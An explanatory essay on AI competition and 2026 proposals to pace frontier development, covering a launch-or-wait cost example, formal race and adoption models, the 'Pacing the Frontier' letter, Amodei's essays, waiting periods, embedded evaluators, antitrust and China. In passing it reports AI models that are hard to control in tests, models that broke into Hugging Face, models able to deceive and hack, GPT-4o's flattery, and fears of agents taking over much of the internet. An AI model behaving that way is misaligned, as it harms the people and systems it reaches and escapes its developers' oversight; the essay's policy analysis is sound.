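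Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The tests behind these opinions are not public, but six days later Amodei said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, which makes the employees' concerns more credible.

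Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep criminals away from them, but the companies would still be running models they had trouble controlling, and fewer outsiders could study them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

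## Why waiting is costly for one firm, and the 2026 proposals to slow together

A company that stops training or holds back a model loses sales, while much of the benefit of waiting goes to people who will never be its customers. Researchers had modelled this problem long before 2026, when staff at the leading developers began asking for ways to slow down together.

### When eight weeks of waiting pays

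Suppose a company's new model has a 4% chance of causing a serious harm if it launches now, and eight more weeks of testing and repairs would cut that to 1%. If the harm would cost $10 billion, waiting reduces the expected loss by 3% of that, or $300 million. With no rival, the delay would cost the company $200 million in profit, so it should wait.

Then a rival launches a similar model. If the company still waits, some customers will leave for good, which raises the cost of waiting to $500 million. The company now does better by launching at once, although its model is as dangerous as before.

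Part of the harm would also fall on other people. If the company expects to bear only 80% of the loss, waiting saves it $240 million instead of $300 million. The rival's model may also cause the same harm even if the company waits. If it would do so half the time, waiting saves society only $150 million. The company would still owe the same amount for damage from its own model, but a manager willing to give up profit for the public's sake would have half as much reason to wait.

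| Situation | Expected loss the company avoids by waiting | Expected loss society avoids | Profit lost by waiting | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, company bears all the harm | $300m | $300m | $200m | Wait |
| Rival launches | $300m | $300m | $500m | Launch |
| Company also bears only 80% of the harm | $240m | $300m | $500m | Launch |
| Rival's model would also cause the harm half the time | $240m | $150m | $500m | Launch |
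| Both companies wait, each bearing 80% of its harm | $240m | $300m | $200m | Wait |

If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, and waiting is again more profitable than launching. But an agreement to wait is fragile. It leaves each company only $40 million better off than launching, so the chance to take $50 million of business from a waiting rival would be enough to break it. The agreement also works only if each company bears more than two-thirds of the harm it causes. Below that share, a company would rather launch even when its rival waits, and only a law or the threat of larger damages in court would make it wait.

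### A race in which teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such competition could reduce safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

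A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its own safety alone. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

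*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean fewer precautions.

They also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster their formulas give when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
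| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is behind takes risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Less enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that lack this knowledge, halving enmity (*e*) reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors. When *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

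The model fits a race for one decisive invention better than a series of product launches. In the model, only the winner's AI can do harm and the race then ends, whereas real companies can each cause an accident and launch again a few months later. The finding about knowledge is still worrying, because benchmark scores show every developer how close its rivals are. The finding doesn't imply that companies should hide their safety work, since the model covers only what teams know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging projects and making agreements that let teams take more precautions than the race allows.

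### Learning about harm before everyone adopts

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how quickly a whole society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may later reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems.

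Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In one example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to happen, and half the industries that had switched to the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

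Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a fast-improving one does more harm if it goes wrong. A short delay also matters less when the gains will keep growing. They found that companies adopt too early, because each counts only the damage it would bear itself.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that people learn about harms just by waiting. He calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only if the technology is in use, and sooner if more people use it.

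In an invented example with his set-up, using a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but if it is harmful, it also does damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 26%, so the expected damage is 1.04 and society should avoid the technology if it can't learn anything. If society can learn by doing and can stop later, it should use the technology fully for one period. It expects to lose 0.04, but has a 74% chance of finding the technology safe and gaining 1 in the next period. If it can't stop, full use makes the loss permanent. The best first step is then just under half-scale use, which has a nearly even chance of revealing any harm and limits the lasting damage.

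That middle course resembles a staged release. Gans found that when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing should slow a planner who would have adopted the technology without it, and can encourage one who would have refused. His article for general readers, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommended small experiments instead of a pause.

His argument is strongest for everyday faults in a model that runs on the developer's own servers. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, became apparent when people used the model, and OpenAI could partly undo it. The argument is weakest for published weights, which nobody can recall, and for catastrophes too rare or too terrible to learn about by trial and error. Neither economic model includes companies taking customers from each other, so both leave out the pressure in the eight-week example.

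### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Fortune (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It did not ask for a pause. The signatories wrote that intense competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying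 the other, although both would gain by cooperating.

OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". But Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The Decoder also found that the signatories disagreed in their personal comments. The letter shows that many insiders wanted the ability to slow down, but not that they agreed on when to use it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

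An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out how developers could pause together when a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, whereas the letter did not specify what would trigger a pause. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

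He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive people and hack computers, so researchers can study how that behaviour arises. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

The plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

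His second essay, on November 30, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the most advanced models. The law would give the government a defined process for blocking a model's release, or even its training and internal use. Amodei still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

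He also wanted companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the new law. In the eight-week example, this liability raises the share of the harm the company bears, which makes waiting more attractive whether or not it has a rival.

### Slowing release and slowing development

Delaying a release does little to prevent accidents inside the company, and it doesn't necessarily slow research, because staff can use the unreleased model to build the next one. Slowing development reduces the risk of such accidents but leaves existing models on the market.

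In November, Anthropic paused general release, which affects customers, and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give staff time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

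A waiting period is another way to slow development. According to Lotz, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to leave time to find a dangerous fault before the model helps build its successor. Amodei suggested that a law should start with 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period.

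Fourteen days is short for testing, since METR took three weeks to test GPT-5. Sixty days would leave time for a full round of tests, some repairs and a second round. But like any fixed delay, it can end regardless of what the tests have found.

Companies also have to decide where the computing power for extra safety work should come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can take it from customers or from research on new abilities. Taking it from customers does not delay new abilities, while taking it from research does, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. When Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cut the chance to 51%. When he assumed 25%, the same shift cut it to 14%. These figures illustrate a trade-off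 and are not forecasts, since they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the proposed delays. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates for the first three measures, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for the last.

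| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | The company's other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | The rule applies throughout the period of fastest progress | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
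| 60- to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for research on new abilities | It starts in January 2027 | About a year before AI progress begins to feed on itself very rapidly |

The figures for waiting periods are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low, and calls the assumption that a waiting period would cover every small improvement generous. The group wants a much larger slowdown, which is a reason to be a little careful with estimates that make Anthropic's steps look small and the group's own proposal look large.

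Still, the direction is plausible, because researchers can keep improving their methods during a six-week delay and use the improvements in the model they train in January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Lifland is roughly right, the delay improves safety much less than Amodei's description suggests, and Anthropic probably loses less of its lead too.

The cap would slow development without making customers wait for computing power. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for research into new abilities from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

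Outsiders would need a way to check any of these limits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. Without this, a company could promise to wait 60 days but still use the new model for research on machines that nobody monitors.

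### Whether safety cases should set the pace

Amodei described two ways to slow the most advanced AI. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of new models until safeguards catch up. He was open to both but preferred the second, according to CyberScoop, because it rewards companies for building safer technology.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a version of that approach in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If it can't, it must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns.

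Westover objects that this may slow companies too late. It also overlooks dangers that don't come from deployment, such as theft of a company's research methods. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to approve. Companies might then carry on dangerously with official approval.

The release of Astra supports the last objection, since OpenAI's leaders judged its safeguards sufficient even though the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A limit on computing power is easier to check because an auditor can measure it. However, it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one, and it would apply regardless of test results. Regulators could set a default limit and tighten it when a model failed a stated test. This would let failed tests slow development further without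 letting a weak argument for safety speed it up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the eight-week example, each company would be tempted to break the agreement in secret, so the agreement needs people who can check whether the companies are keeping it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents.

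Anthropic has since brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic wrote in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. The groups' evaluators work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

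These evaluators could, for example, confirm that staff waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but they can't make a company stop.

### The antitrust problem

The most useful agreements may be illegal. In the eight-week example, waiting becomes worthwhile again once both companies do it, because customers can no longer go elsewhere. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to leave customers without a choice. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

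On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to work together on pacing, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. But on September 18, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

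Publicly supporting an idea differs from making a promise to rivals, and Anthropic says it acted alone when it delayed its training in November. But a lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of even useful safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for such talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid much of the problem, because companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

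### China and models with published weights

American companies and officials fear that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, where developers often publish their models' weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay shortened that lead by the full six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A year's delay would eliminate the lead unless China slowed down too.

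China might slow down partly because American companies do. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would then have less to copy or steal. The effect depends on what the Americans slow. Rivals can't train on a model's answers until it is released, so delaying the release prevents that kind of copying in the meantime. Spies could still steal the model's weights, so better security, one of Amodei's reasons for the delay, also protects the American lead.

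Amodei wants to preserve the American lead over China with export controls while seeking a safety agreement with the Chinese government. Lifland thinks this underestimates the time needed. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement. It proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations fail, it proposes resuming research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

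### Whether caution is always punished

Anthropic's shares rose 7% on the morning it disclosed the training delay, which suggests that investors do not always punish caution, but the rise may have other explanations. According to Nolan, people in the industry had shared rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also did not withdraw any product from the market, since it concerned a model that Anthropic had not started to train.

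Caution may also help a company hire. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

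This could change the result of the eight-week example. If waiting attracts researchers whose work is worth $300 million to the company, the loss falls from $500 million to $200 million, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile. The evidence for an effect that large is thin, because it is mostly Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think it will get them a job at Anthropic.

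Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards more powerful AI. If even the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes, improving them does not justify speeding up AI development.

Other critics think Anthropic's measures are too small. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project said Amodei's second essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough.

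Some readers suspected that the delay was mainly for show. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. The embedded evaluators could help settle the question by publishing when the next training run was originally due to start and how Anthropic used its chips during the six weeks.
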